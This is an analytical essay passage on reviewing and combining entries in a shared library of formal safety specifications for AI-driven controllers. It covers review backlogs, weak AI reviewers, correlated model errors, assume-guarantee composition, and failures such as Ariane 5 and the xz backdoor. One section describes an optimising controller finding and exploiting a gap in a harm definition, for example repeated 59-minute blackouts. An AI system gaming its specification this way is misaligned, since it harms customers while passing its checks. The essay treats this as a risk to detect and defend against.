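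Given the growth in volume, these percentages mean that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number with no human review rose ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Careful review at the company therefore grew, but much more slowly than the amount of code.

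He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat and report that reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, did not become more common. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A flat revert rate would be even weaker evidence of quality in a specification library. Developers usually undo a change because something stops working, but a definition of "blackout" that is too narrow causes no such failure.

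This was one company with generous AI budgets and an unusually strong commitment to AI, but open-source projects show a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in AI research and development projects. As signs of AI authorship increased, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, even on changes with no sign of AI. Among contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Other AI-written changes usually had less human review than changes without signs of AI, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who submitted the changes more than how they wrote them.

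Heavy workloads can also make people worse at reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who had a lot to review, reports that the pressure can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. He and colleagues also cite warnings from older research that people start to rely too much on automation when they can't keep up with what they supervise.

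The company's figures can't show whether that happened there. A reviewer might approve a change without comment because an AI review had made them careless, or because the AI had already found the obvious problems and the author had fixed them. A controlled test could distinguish between these explanations. The library would plant faults in some patches and show a random half of the reviewers an AI verdict of "no problems found". If reviewers without the verdict found 70% of the faults and those who saw it found 50%, the verdict would be making reviews substantially worse. Detecting a difference that large would take about 90 reviews in each group, or 540 hours in total at three hours per review. That is nearly two weeks of the invented library's whole capacity, but the test would be worth running before every reviewer starts seeing such verdicts.

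### How much work reuse saves

These figures cover only new changes, but a library also saves work whenever another application uses an existing entry. Suppose 100 applications each use 10 entries, and a full review of an entry takes 40 hours. Reviewing every application's entries separately would take 40,000 hours. If the applications instead shared 50 entries, each fully reviewed once, and checking that an entry fits a particular application took five hours, the total would be 7,000 hours.

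| Work | Separate entries | Shared library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full reviews | 1,000 × 40 = 40,000 hours | 50 × 40 = 2,000 hours |
| Checks that an entry fits its use | Part of the full review | 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 hours |
| Total | 40,000 hours | 7,000 hours |

At 300 hours a week, the work takes less than six months, down from about two and a half years. Fit checks now take up 71% of the time. If ten times as many applications used the same 50 entries, fit checks would take up 96%.

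In a fit check, an engineer compares the entry's recorded limits with the new application. The harm entry for a neighbourhood might cover 1,000 households with no home ventilators, which would make it unsuitable for a street with a hospital. Software can compare household numbers and temperature ranges, but only someone who knows the street can tell whether a resident has a ventilator at home. The application's own engineers must therefore do most of the work, and they may be tempted to skip it because the entry already has a reviewer's name on it.

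On these figures, sharing saves time as long as a fit check takes less than 38 hours on average. An entry used by only one application takes 45 hours if shared and 40 if private, but with two users the time falls to 25 hours each. Some of the time saved could go towards better reviews. If reviewers spent 400 hours on each shared entry instead of 40, the total would be 25,000 hours, still well below the 40,000 needed without sharing. This may be the best argument for sharing, because no team working on a single application would have time to examine a definition of harm so thoroughly.

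Changes to entries reduce the time saved. An entry has 20 uses on average, so changing its meaning could require 100 hours of new fit checks, on top of the three hours for reviewing the patch. If agents keep proposing small improvements to popular entries, the library may have to group them into occasional releases.

### Choosing what people read

Dropping human review to clear the backlog can make some sense for code, because a team can test the code against a specification. *Level Up!* quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." But if nobody reads the specification either, nobody has checked what the tests and proofs are supposed to show.

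A library can instead sort patches by risk. Mathlib's volunteers already sort theirs for convenience. The Lean community's *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* has sections for easy changes and for new contributors, and a page for maintainers with little time. A safety library would need to sort by the damage a mistake could do, and software can reliably do part of this sorting. The proof checker can check a patch that changes only a proof, but a person should review any change to a definition, an assumption or a threshold.

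If 450 of the week's 500 patches changed only proofs, the 30 reviewers could assign two readers to each of the other 50, which would take all 300 of their hours. But the agents in Dalrymple's original workflow drafted world models and specifications, so most of their patches would change meanings. The reviewers would then have to rank those patches too, and a patch's size would be a poor guide. For example, changing "in a row" to "in total" in the blackout rule alters two words but determines whether a controller may cut a street's power for 59 minutes in every hour.

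He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer examine. Deciding in advance helps because a reviewer with a long queue has a motive to call the next patch low-risk.

People can also read a random sample of the low-risk patches. Sampling is good at estimating how common faults are, but poor at removing them. If 25 of 500 patches are faulty and reviewers read a random 100, they will see about five of the faulty ones, and the other 20 or so will enter the library.

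If reviewers examine 59 random patches and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the patches are faulty. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is faulty, they would need to examine about 3,000 random patches without finding a fault, which would take the whole team 30 weeks. Both figures are correct only if reviewers recognise every fault. If they recognise only half, finding no faults in 59 patches would let them conclude only that fewer than about 10% are faulty.

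Sampling is more useful when finding one fault leads to a wider search. If a sampled patch treats minutes as hours, reviewers can hold back everything the same agent wrote that week. Sampling also gives an independent estimate of how well the risk sorting works, provided that reviewers choose the sample at random rather than letting an AI system choose it.

### AI reviewers that object

AI systems can read all 500 patches, but it is less clear whether they can tell which are ready. Xie and colleagues tested this on versions of Mathlib contributions that had passed the automatic checks. They labelled a version ready if Mathlib's maintainers accepted it, and not ready if its author later revised it or the maintainers never accepted the contribution. Two AI coding agents each judged 500 versions of both kinds. The agents could inspect the surrounding library but not the discussion or the outcome.

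Codex, running GPT-5.4, identified 92% of the ready versions but only 12% of those that were not ready. Extra diagnostics and the author's description didn't help Codex, which identified 15% of the unready versions without them. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, also identified 12% of the unready versions, and it returned a usable answer in only 56% of all cases. The labels are imperfect because people sometimes abandon a contribution for reasons unrelated to its quality, but excluding contributions that were never accepted hardly changed the overall results.

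From the published percentages, we calculate that Codex approved about 875 of the 1,000 versions and rejected 83. Of the approved versions, 460 (53%) were ready. Picking versions at random would have given 50%, so Codex's approval was almost no evidence that a version was ready. Of the rejections, 60 (72%) were correct. These figures favour using such a system to raise objections, but never treating a lack of objections as approval.

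The type of question may also matter. GPT-5.2 found most of the known errors when Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked it about specific kinds of error, although it also raised many false alarms. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but a list of precise questions may produce more objections than a request for an overall verdict. Newer models may also do better at both.

False alarms take less of reviewers' time if each objection comes with an example. An engineer could spend an hour investigating "This definition may be too weak", but needs only a few minutes to judge "Under this definition, a household without power for 1,416 minutes of the day has not had a serious blackout", once software has confirmed that the entry gives that result. A library could show reviewers only objections that include such an example, but reviewers would then miss warnings about things the world model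 doesn't represent, such as spoiled medicine.

### When the reviewer has the author's blind spots

An AI reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the AI author. This is most likely when both are copies of one model, but different models can share mistakes too. They may have learned from the same textbooks or been given the same brief that omits home ventilators. Even if the two systems had nothing in common at the start, when an author keeps revising a draft until a particular reviewer accepts it, the remaining mistakes are the ones that reviewer can't detect.

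In some proposals, two models judge each patch separately, and people read only the patches on which the models disagree. Suppose each model misjudges 50 of the 500 patches. The method's value then depends on how many of these mistakes the models share.

| Relation between their mistakes | Patches on which they disagree | Wrong verdicts that people never see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 90 | 5 |
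| 30 of the 50 in common | 40 | 30 |
| All 50 in common | 0 | 50 |

If the two models make mistakes independently, the method works very well. The reviewers read 90 patches in 270 hours, which is within their capacity, and only five wrong verdicts go undetected. In the worst case, the models make all the same mistakes. This would look best on a dashboard, because the models would never disagree and the reviewers would have nothing to read. A low rate of disagreement could therefore mean either that both models are excellent or that they make the same mistakes.

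Adding more models would not solve this. If all of them misjudge the same 30 patches because they lack the same fact, a tenth model will misjudge them too. In the Mathlib results, Codex and Claude Code each caught 12% of the versions that weren't ready, so even if they caught entirely different ones, together they would have missed 76%.

Planted faults can also test whether two models make independent mistakes. Suppose a second model misses 20% of all planted faults. If it also misses 20% of the ones the first model missed, their mistakes look independent. If it misses 90% of those, it adds little as a second reader. People can only plant faults they have thought of, so the test would not reveal a blind spot that the models share with the people who designed it.

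For that reason, different sources of information may matter more than different models. A reviewer with ten years of customer complaints might notice the repeated 59-minute cuts, while three leading models that have read only the specification all miss them. The interviews in HASH's supply-chain work also suggest this, since Vilkinsons reports that much of the important knowledge is in experts' heads and not in any document.

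### Limiting what enters the queue

A library can also reduce the number of patches that reach its reviewers, as open-source projects have started to do. ezyang (2026) writes in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* that some projects now refuse all outside contributions and others quickly ban people who misuse AI. The developers of Godot (2026), an open-source game engine, say in their contribution policy that they have few qualified reviewers and that AI-generated submissions have made an existing backlog worse.

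Banning outside contributors takes effect immediately, but it could exclude the people a specification library needs most. A nurse who knows which patients depend on electricity at home may have only one correction to propose in her life. The ban would also do little to shorten the queue, because most of the 500 patches in the example would come from the programme's own AI agents. A quota for each team would work better. With room for 100 patches a week, a team with 20 agents would have to choose its best proposals, and the library could give extra places to teams that review other people's work. Teams might respond by packing several changes into one patch, so the quota should count review hours instead of patches.

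Mathlib's community has discussed a gentler option, the "merely true" proposal from Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, which thequantummilkman describes as diverting AI-generated contributions to a separate library. That makes sense for theorems, because the proof checker guarantees that each one is at least true, but it offers no such guarantee for a definition of harm. A separate library of unreviewed definitions could still be useful for experiments, but the software should prevent anyone from using them in a certificate for a working grid.

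With these limits in place, the 30 reviewers might divide their week like this:

| Work | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Two readers for each of 30 patches that change a meaning | 180 |
| A random sample of 20 patches that the sorting marked as low-risk | 60 |
| 240 AI objections with worked examples, at 15 minutes each | 60 |

The team could try this division and adjust it as the sample and planted faults reveal where mistakes get through. If agents propose more than 30 changes of meaning in a week, the extra ones have to wait. Delays would be a serious problem for some applications, but an engineer can keep using the previous version of an entry in the meantime, unless somebody has found a fault in it.

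## Combining reviewed entries

A grid controller may depend on dozens of entries, which reviewers normally examine one at a time. The specification that engineers assemble from them still needs its own review, because entries that are each correct under their own assumptions can be wrong in combination. The assumptions may conflict, or two authors may have used the same word differently.

The programme's largest ambitions depend on combining reviewed entries. The most ambitious goal in ARIA's April 2024 call for theory proposals is a single composite model of every process critical for protecting humanity from catastrophe. Nobody could review such a model in one piece, so people would have to draw conclusions about the whole from checks on the parts.

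### How correct parts can conflict

Suppose a substation can supply 10 MW, and three reviewed entries assume that 4 MW of it is always reserved for the hospital, the car chargers and the water pumps respectively. Any two of these assumptions can hold together, but all three would need 12 MW. No scenario in the combined model satisfies all three, so every proof about the model is vacuous, and even a controller that blacks out the whole city would pass verification.

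A reviewer who compared these entries in pairs would find nothing wrong, but software can check them all together by searching for a day that satisfies every assumption. Reviewers already run this search on individual entries, but someone has to repeat it for every new combination.

Conflicts of meaning are harder to detect. In a billing entry, "customer" might mean a supply contract, while in a harm entry it means a household. If each contract covers a block of 40 flats, a rule that at most five customers may lose supply would let a controller cut off 200 households when "customer" is read as a contract. Giving the two meanings different types would force somebody to write a conversion between them, but a careless author could write "one contract is one household" and the software would accept it.

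The word "harmed" can also mean different things in different entries. In a grid entry it might mean losing power for more than an hour, and in an epidemic entry it might mean catching a disease. If each entry limits the chance of its own kind of harm to 10⁻⁴ per day, the chance that someone suffers either kind can be as high as 2 × 10⁻⁴ per day. An author who wants 10⁻⁴ overall has to divide that limit between the two entries.

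The combined specification also needs a single definition of "doing nothing" to compare against. An epidemic entry might compare each policy with having no lockdown, while a grid entry might compare the controller with the operators' usual procedures. Somebody must therefore decide whether the comparison run includes a lockdown. If it doesn't, overloads that the lockdown would have caused under any controller could count against the controller being assessed.

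### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers can use assume-guarantee reasoning to handle conflicting assumptions, but not conflicting meanings. Each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs, and the guarantee holds as long as the assumption does. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) traces the technique to work by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli in 1985.

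In their basic version, a component has a state, receives an input at each step and produces an output that depends only on its state. Certifying it takes two proofs:

- φ(s) ∧ α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i)): if the state s is safe and the input i meets the assumption α, the next state u(s, i) is safe too.
- φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s)): if the state is safe, the output v(s) meets the guarantee γ.

A component that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe for as long as its inputs meet the assumption.

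The connections between components also need a certificate, which again takes two proofs. The first must show that the guarantees of all the components, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply each component's assumption. The second must show that the components' guarantees imply the guarantee people want for the whole system. The whole system then has a certificate, and nobody has to analyse all its joint states. This can save a lot of work, since two components with 1,000 states each have a million joint states.

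Dalrymple expected most guarantees in the programme to have the form "if condition A holds for a subsystem at one time, then the probability of B at a later time lies within a stated range". Anyone who reuses such a guarantee has to show that A holds in the new setting.

### A grid model and an epidemic model

To show why models from different fields have to work together, Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives the example of a lockdown changing demand patterns on the power grid. The thesis does not work the example out, so the figures here are invented.

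A 10 MW cable supplies a district of 10,000 homes. At midday, an occupied home uses 1 kW and an empty one uses 0.3 kW. The AI controller may use up to 4 MW to charge cars. In ordinary weeks, at most 40% of the homes are occupied at midday, so the homes use at most 5.8 MW and the total load is at most 9.8 MW. The grid entry guarantees that the cable never overloads, assuming that at most 40% of homes are occupied.

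The epidemic entry models infections and the government's response. During a lockdown almost everyone stays at home, so this entry guarantees only that at most 90% of homes are occupied at midday. Reviewers have approved both entries, and both are correct.

| What the proof of the whole must show | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The epidemic entry's guarantee holds under its assumptions | Yes |
| The grid entry's guarantee holds under its assumptions | Yes |
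| "At most 90% occupied" implies "at most 40% occupied" | No |
| The grid entry's guarantee implies that the district's cable never overloads | Yes |

The third line fails because in a lockdown the homes alone could use 9.3 MW, and 4 MW of charging would bring the load to 13.3 MW. The grid guarantee is true, but it assumes the level of demand seen in ordinary weeks.

The engineers could limit charging to 0.7 MW every day, which is enough for 100 cars at 7 kW each, compared with 571 before. Or they could give the controller an ordinary mode and a lockdown mode. In its theory call, ARIA asks for this kind of composition, in which a model has alternative modes with specified transitions between them. The transition needs its own assumption about when the operator switches modes, because if the switch comes a day after the lockdown begins, the cable can overload on that day.

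In this example, the engineers at least learn of the problem when the proof fails. They would get no warning if the grid entry had no variable for occupied homes and instead contained a demand forecast fitted to five ordinary years. Such an entry is plausible because, as AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* points out, demand forecasts still depend heavily on historical patterns and human judgement. Software could run this grid model alongside the epidemic model with no connection between them, and the resulting certificate would be valid for a world in which people stay at home all day but use electricity as if they were at work.

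### When two entries depend on each other

Two entries can also affect each other. Suppose the grid entry guarantees power as long as infections stay low, because the grid needs healthy repair crews. The epidemic entry guarantees low infections as long as homes have power, because people without heating would crowd into public halls. Each guarantee supplies the other's assumption, but that alone doesn't show that both hold.

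Together, the two entries don't guarantee both power and low infections. A winter with no power and high infections is consistent with both entries, since neither guarantees anything once its assumption fails. In general, "A if B" and "B if A" are both true when A and B are both false.

This circular reasoning is sound if each guarantee for tomorrow depends only on what happens up to today, and if both conditions hold at the start. Homes have power and infections are low on day 0, so both assumptions are met and both guarantees hold on day 1. The same argument then covers day 2 and every later day. Capucci and Myers's basic machines have the necessary delay, because an output depends on the current state and the next input can affect only later outputs. The argument would fail in a model where power and infections determined each other within the same step, because neither guarantee could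 be established before the other.

A delay does not help with circular guarantees that something will eventually happen. For example, suppose a gas power station is guaranteed to restart eventually if the gas pumps eventually have electricity, and the pumps are guaranteed to have electricity eventually if the power station restarts. After a total blackout, both could stay off forever without violating either guarantee. Restarting them requires a power source that doesn't depend on the station, such as a diesel generator that can start the pumps.

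### What the theory covers so far

Grid engineers also want disturbances to die away. They can prove this with a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far a system is from its resting state and falls as the system settles. Two systems that each settle on their own can still become unstable when each disturbs the other.

Take two neighbouring grid areas with disturbances x and y, which follow the equations x′ = −x + ky and y′ = −y + kx. The number k is how strongly each area disturbs the other. For x² + y², a simple Lyapunov function, one can prove

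(x² + y²)′ ≤ −(1 − k²)(x² + y²).

If k is 0.5, the total falls at a rate of at least 0.75 times its size. If k is 2, the bound no longer shows any decay, and some disturbances do grow. Capucci and Myers call the part of the decay that the connection uses up, here k², the "slack". Their rule adds up the slack from every connection and requires that some decay remains for every size of disturbance. An engineer who connects a third area can therefore check whether enough decay is left without redoing the whole analysis.

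They also prove a rule, similar to sound abstraction, that lets a detailed model inherit the certificate of a simpler model it maps onto. A library could then keep one simple, well-reviewed grid model and certify more detailed versions against it.

ARIA helped to fund this work, which is still theoretical, and Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to later research. Apart from its results on stability, the work covers only requirements that the state stays safe at every step, so it could not express a requirement that the power station eventually restarts. Capucci and Myers hope to cover such requirements with more general certificates, including two kinds published in 2025.

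For random systems, the basic combination also treats the components' randomness as independent. Suppose one winter day in 100 is cold enough to cause a surge in both heating and hospital admissions. If each model generates its surge independently, the combined model will have both surges on one day in 10,000, but in reality they coincide on one day in 100. Engineers can avoid this mistake by making the weather a shared input to both models, if they notice the common cause.

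*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment in combining guarantees for neural controllers. A simulated agent had to cross a square of nine rooms without touching the walls while random noise disturbed its movements. The researchers could not prove any guarantee for a single controller trained on the whole journey. They then divided the journey into shorter trips and trained a separate controller for each. Every trip had to end in a small region from which the next controller's guarantee applied.

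| Part of the route | Proven chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| First trip | At least 72.3% |
| Second trip | At least 61.5% |
| Third trip | At least 74.5% |
| Whole route | At least 33.0% |

Multiplying the three figures gives the result for the whole route, apart from rounding. The multiplication is valid because each guarantee holds from every point in its starting region, however the agent arrived there. But the guarantee weakens with every part. For another route in the table of verified trips, which has five parts, multiplying the figures gives only about 20%.

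Dividing the task produced a guarantee of 33% where there had been none, which is a real advance but far from what a grid needs. To keep the total chance of failure below 10⁻⁴, three equally reliable parts would each need a chance of failure below about 1 in 30,000. The method may also fail to find a controller, and its bounds can be much lower than the true chance of success. Žikelić and Thomas Henzinger, who both co-wrote the nine-room study, also co-wrote one of the 2025 papers that Capucci and Myers want to build on. That paper extends this kind of certificate to a broader class of requirements on behaviour over unlimited time.

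Ammann lists both studies as further reading in the May 2026 thesis and says the theory teams will deliver "a library of composability results". The thesis does not list these results, but they would presumably be theorems like those Capucci and Myers prove, stating which guarantees still hold when components are connected in particular ways. In its theory call, ARIA also asks that a small change to one component should require only a small change to the proof about the whole system. Both would make combinations easier to check, but engineers would still have to decide which connections to include.

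### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the failure to software from Ariane 4 that had worked on that rocket but relied on an assumption that was false for Ariane 5.

The software was part of the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's position and movement. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the previous 72-millisecond cycle.

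The calculation was useless after lift-off, but it kept running because Ariane 4 had needed it in case the countdown paused late. Ariane 4's operators had used this feature once, in 1989. The project partners kept it in Ariane 5 for commonality, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

The engineers had considered the danger and found seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The source code did not record the reason. According to Lions, the amount of documentation hid the agreed assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody had intended this.

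The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so a supplier could satisfy the specification without considering how the new rocket would fly. Lions concludes that a declaration of the unit's operating limits would have exposed the mismatch, and that such declarations should be mandatory for critical equipment. In assume-guarantee terms, the unit guaranteed correct flight data as long as the number stayed within range, but nobody had to prove that it would do so on Ariane 5.

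Tests of the combined system also missed the problem. In simulations of complete flights, engineers replaced the real inertial units with specially written software, which did not reproduce the error. Lions writes that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have revealed it. Engineers could repeat this mistake with a library if they tested a combination using simplified stand-ins for its entries.

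The fault led to a crash because the main computer interpreted the diagnostic pattern that the inertial unit sent when it failed as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket veered off course.

### Assumed requirements in car parts

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, was meant to cover the whole supply chain, but component makers often did not know how carmakers would use their parts, as Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* explains. The standard therefore lets a supplier develop a part against assumed requirements, as a "safety element out of context".

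Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists what a part's supplier has to assume, including timing limits, electrical characteristics and the safety mechanisms in the rest of the vehicle. The supplier tests the part under those assumptions and writes a safety manual for the carmaker. The company that integrates the part must then confirm that the manual's assumptions hold in its own system. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, defines "safe" software as software that meets particular safety requirements under stated conditions, so a carmaker cannot tell from the label alone whether the part is safe in a given car.

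A library could adopt the same practice by requiring evidence for every assumption. For the district's grid entry, the form might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence from the team that reuses the entry |
| --- | --- |
| At most 40% of homes are occupied at midday | A proof from another entry's guarantee, or local data and a plan for exceptions |
| Chargers obey a new limit within one minute | Tests of the chargers installed in the district |
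| The cable can carry 10 MW | The manufacturer's rating and a recent inspection |

Software could withhold a certificate for the combined system while any row lacks evidence, but it could not determine whether the evidence is good. The car industry's routine is also incomplete. *Systematic application of ISO 26262 on a SEooC*, a peer-reviewed paper on reusing such parts, says that the standard lacks a systematic process for putting the idea into practice.

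Ammann adds that a team building on another team's verified component needs good reason to believe that the proof covers the version it received. If the supplier has changed the software since the proof, the certificate may not apply even if every assumption on the form is true.

### What to check after every part has passed

Software can do much of the remaining work. It can search for a day on which all the assumptions hold, list the conditions that still need proof, find circular dependencies that contain no delay, and add up the limits on harm. A reviewer should look at the results but doesn't need to repeat the calculations.

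Finding missing connections between entries requires people who know the subject. For each pair of entries, they should ask whether anything in the first could change an input, a probability or a rule in the second, and then ask the reverse. Ten entries require 90 such questions, which would take seven and a half hours at five minutes each. That seems reasonable for a grid that serves a city. An electrical engineer working alone might not think of a lockdown, so the group should include someone from each field the entries cover.

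Reviewers also need to compare definitions by applying every entry to the same case. For instance, they could follow one family in a block of flats through a day of lockdown and a two-hour power cut, checking whether the billing entry counts the family as a customer, whether both entries place the family at home, and which kinds of harm the combined specification covers.

Some harms appear only when entries are combined. Suppose the grid entry excludes home ventilators because the district has none, while the epidemic entry allows hospitals to send patients home with ventilators when wards are full. The grid entry's restriction is clearly stated, and the epidemic entry may be right about what hospitals will do. But in a severe outbreak, a power cut could kill a patient at home, and neither entry has a rule to prevent this. Reviewers would have to add one to the combined specification.

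The reviewers should also decide which of the proof's assumptions the operator must monitor after deployment. In this district, the operator could estimate midday occupancy from smart meters and reduce charging before occupancy reaches 40%. The reviewers would need to set the occupancy level that triggers the reduction low enough to give the chargers time to respond.

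## How an error in a shared entry spreads and how it is corrected

Some faults will get into the library however carefully people review entries. A faulty entry affects every application that uses it, whether directly or through something built on it. The damage depends on the kind of error and how long it goes unnoticed.

### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example | Effect on proofs | Who would notice |
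| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradictory assumptions | Reserve stations always cover demand, and the evening has a shortage | Every requirement becomes provable | Anyone who runs a search for a day that satisfies all the assumptions |
| Definition of harm too narrow | Power cuts of 59 minutes don't count, however often they happen | Bad controllers pass | Customers, after deployment |
| Definition of harm too broad | A repair that the customer agreed to counts as harm | Good controllers fail | Engineers whose proofs fail |
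| Wrong parameter | The entry understates how often a charging switch fails | Every bound that uses the figure is wrong | Anyone who pools failure records from many sites |
| Outdated model | Many homes have installed solar panels since | Proofs no longer apply where the world has changed | Operators at those sites, if they monitor the right quantities |

A contradiction does the most damage to the proofs, but reviewers can often find it with the vacuity tests in an ordinary review. The narrow definition is the most worrying of the five because every certificate that relies on it is valid, the controller behaves as the world model predicts, and the people harmed may not know that the library exists.

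A wrong parameter can go unnoticed at any single site. Suppose the entry puts the chance that a charging switch fails at one in 100,000 per day, but the true figure is one in 10,000. If the specification allows a one in 10,000 chance of an overload per day, and a failed switch causes an overload, the switch alone brings the risk to the limit. An operator with one switch would see a failure about once in 27 years. Across 200 neighbourhoods with one switch each, there would be about seven failures a year, while the entry's figure implies fewer than one. Someone who collected the records from every site could find the error within a year. If the entry had overstated the failure rate, the proofs would still hold, and the operators would only be more cautious than necessary.

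An outdated model can still be accurate in some towns, so the library may need to restrict where the entry is used instead of withdrawing it everywhere.

### One shared entry or 200 separate ones

Suppose an application relies on 30 entries, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. At an error rate of 0.1%, that chance would fall to 3%.

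If 200 deployments need the same entry, such as a definition of harm, each could write its own version or they could all share one.

| Arrangement | Error rate | Expected number of flawed deployments | Chance that none is flawed | Chance that all 200 are flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 separate entries | 1% | 2 | 13% | Practically zero |
| One shared entry | 1% | 2 | 99% | 1% |
| One shared entry with better review | 0.1% | 0.2 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

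Sharing alone doesn't change the expected number of flawed deployments. It replaces a few scattered errors with a small chance of the same error everywhere. The expected number falls only if users put some of the time they save into better review. Ten times as much review per entry may well be feasible, but nobody has measured whether it would cut the error rate tenfold.

Even then, the expected number of flawed deployments may be the wrong measure. A city can cope with two neighbourhoods losing power by bringing in repair crews and spare generators from elsewhere, but it cannot cope with 200 losing power on the same evening. If damage grows with the square of the number of flawed deployments, the expected damage is about 6 units with separate entries, 400 with a shared entry that has a 1% error rate, and 40 if that rate is 0.1%. The rate would have to fall to about 0.015% for the shared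 entry to match the separate ones.

The calculation probably understates the risk from separate entries, though, because their errors would not be fully independent. Many of the 200 authors would use the same AI model to write the first draft, or copy the same regulation. If half of the 1% error rate came from a source they all shared, there would be a 0.5% chance that all 200 entries were wrong together, which is five times the risk with the well-reviewed shared entry.

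The case for sharing entries depends mostly on whether the savings are used for extra review. If they were used for something else, pooling everyone's entries would leave the expected number of errors unchanged and make the worst case more severe.

### A controller looks for the hole

In these sums, an error causes damage only by chance, but a controller that minimises cost will tend to find the error. Suppose a definition of harm wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the possible daily plans. A controller that picked plans at random would choose a wrongly accepted one about once in three years. One that compared 10,000 plans a day would find about ten of them on an average day, and none on only about one day in 22,000. Such a plan will often be the cheapest, because it leaves out something expensive that a correct definition would have required, so the controller might choose a harmful plan every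 day.

Testing on random days would therefore underestimate the danger. Sharing the definition makes the problem worse, because 200 controllers trained against it may all learn to exploit the same gap.

Before approving an entry, reviewers could train a strong optimiser to run the grid as cheaply as the definition allows, then look at the simulated days it produces. With the 60-minute blackout rule, one of those days would probably include repeated 59-minute power cuts.

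### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

Shared software offers the best evidence on how errors spread, because millions of systems already depend on common components.

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt connections. The bug had been in the code for more than two years when researchers disclosed it in April 2014. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Li, Weaver and colleagues, 2014) estimates that it let attackers read protected memory on 24–55% of popular encrypted websites. The repair shows both the strength and the weakness of sharing. About 93% of the sites in one analysis had installed the corrected software within three weeks. But attackers might already have stolen the sites' secret keys, so administrators also needed to replace and revoke their certificates, which browsers use to confirm a site's identity. Only 13% of the sites did so.

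*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) found that even organisations with Extended Validation certificates, which require stricter identity checks, were slow to respond. Weeks after the announcement, they had not reissued 67% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 88%. Proof certificates are different from website certificates, but a specification library would face the same difficulty, because correcting an entry does not cancel the proof certificates that operators obtained under the old version.

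Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that records events in Java programs. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, traces the flaw to a feature that a member of the public proposed in July 2013. The project's volunteers reviewed and accepted it through their standard process, apparently within about a day. The feature allowed an attacker who could get text into a program's log to run code on the machine. Nobody reported the flaw to the project until November 2021. By then, developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages.

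The Board concluded that a focused review by someone with enough security experience could have found the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers had no resources for one. The flaw remained in Log4j's open code for eight years despite thousands of users, which is evidence against relying on the number of users to find errors.

One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the flaw, and the Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. But attackers exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, and by July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used it.

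The third case was deliberate. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs how an attacker spent more than two years, from October 2021 to March 2024, becoming a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a data compression tool. The project had one long-standing maintainer. Other accounts, probably fake, added pressure and credibility, while the attacker contributed code, handled translations and looked after the build system. The attacker then inserted a backdoor that could give the holder of a particular key access to other people's Linux servers.

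According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. The attack targeted OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ Utils in its original form, but some Linux distributions had modified it to use another component, which loaded the XZ Utils compression code. An engineer who checked only OpenSSH's direct dependencies would have missed the connection.

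The attacker hid the malicious code in a test file. The instructions that activated it were in the release package but not in the public source code, so a reviewer could have read every line of the source without seeing them. A specification library can prevent this trick by ensuring that the proof checker loads exactly the text that people reviewed.

A developer at Microsoft found the backdoor after noticing that logins were using an unusual amount of processor time. In *Lessons from XZ Utils*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency attributes the early discovery to the openness of the code, which supports the argument for having many readers. But Przymus and Durieux also mention luck. A malicious change to a definition, such as replacing "in total" with "in a row", would be harder to notice because it would not slow anything down.

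*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes requiring several people to review each change and recording every signature in a public log. This would remove the dependence on a single maintainer if the library confirms that the reviewers are different people, since an attacker can use fake accounts, as happened in the xz case.

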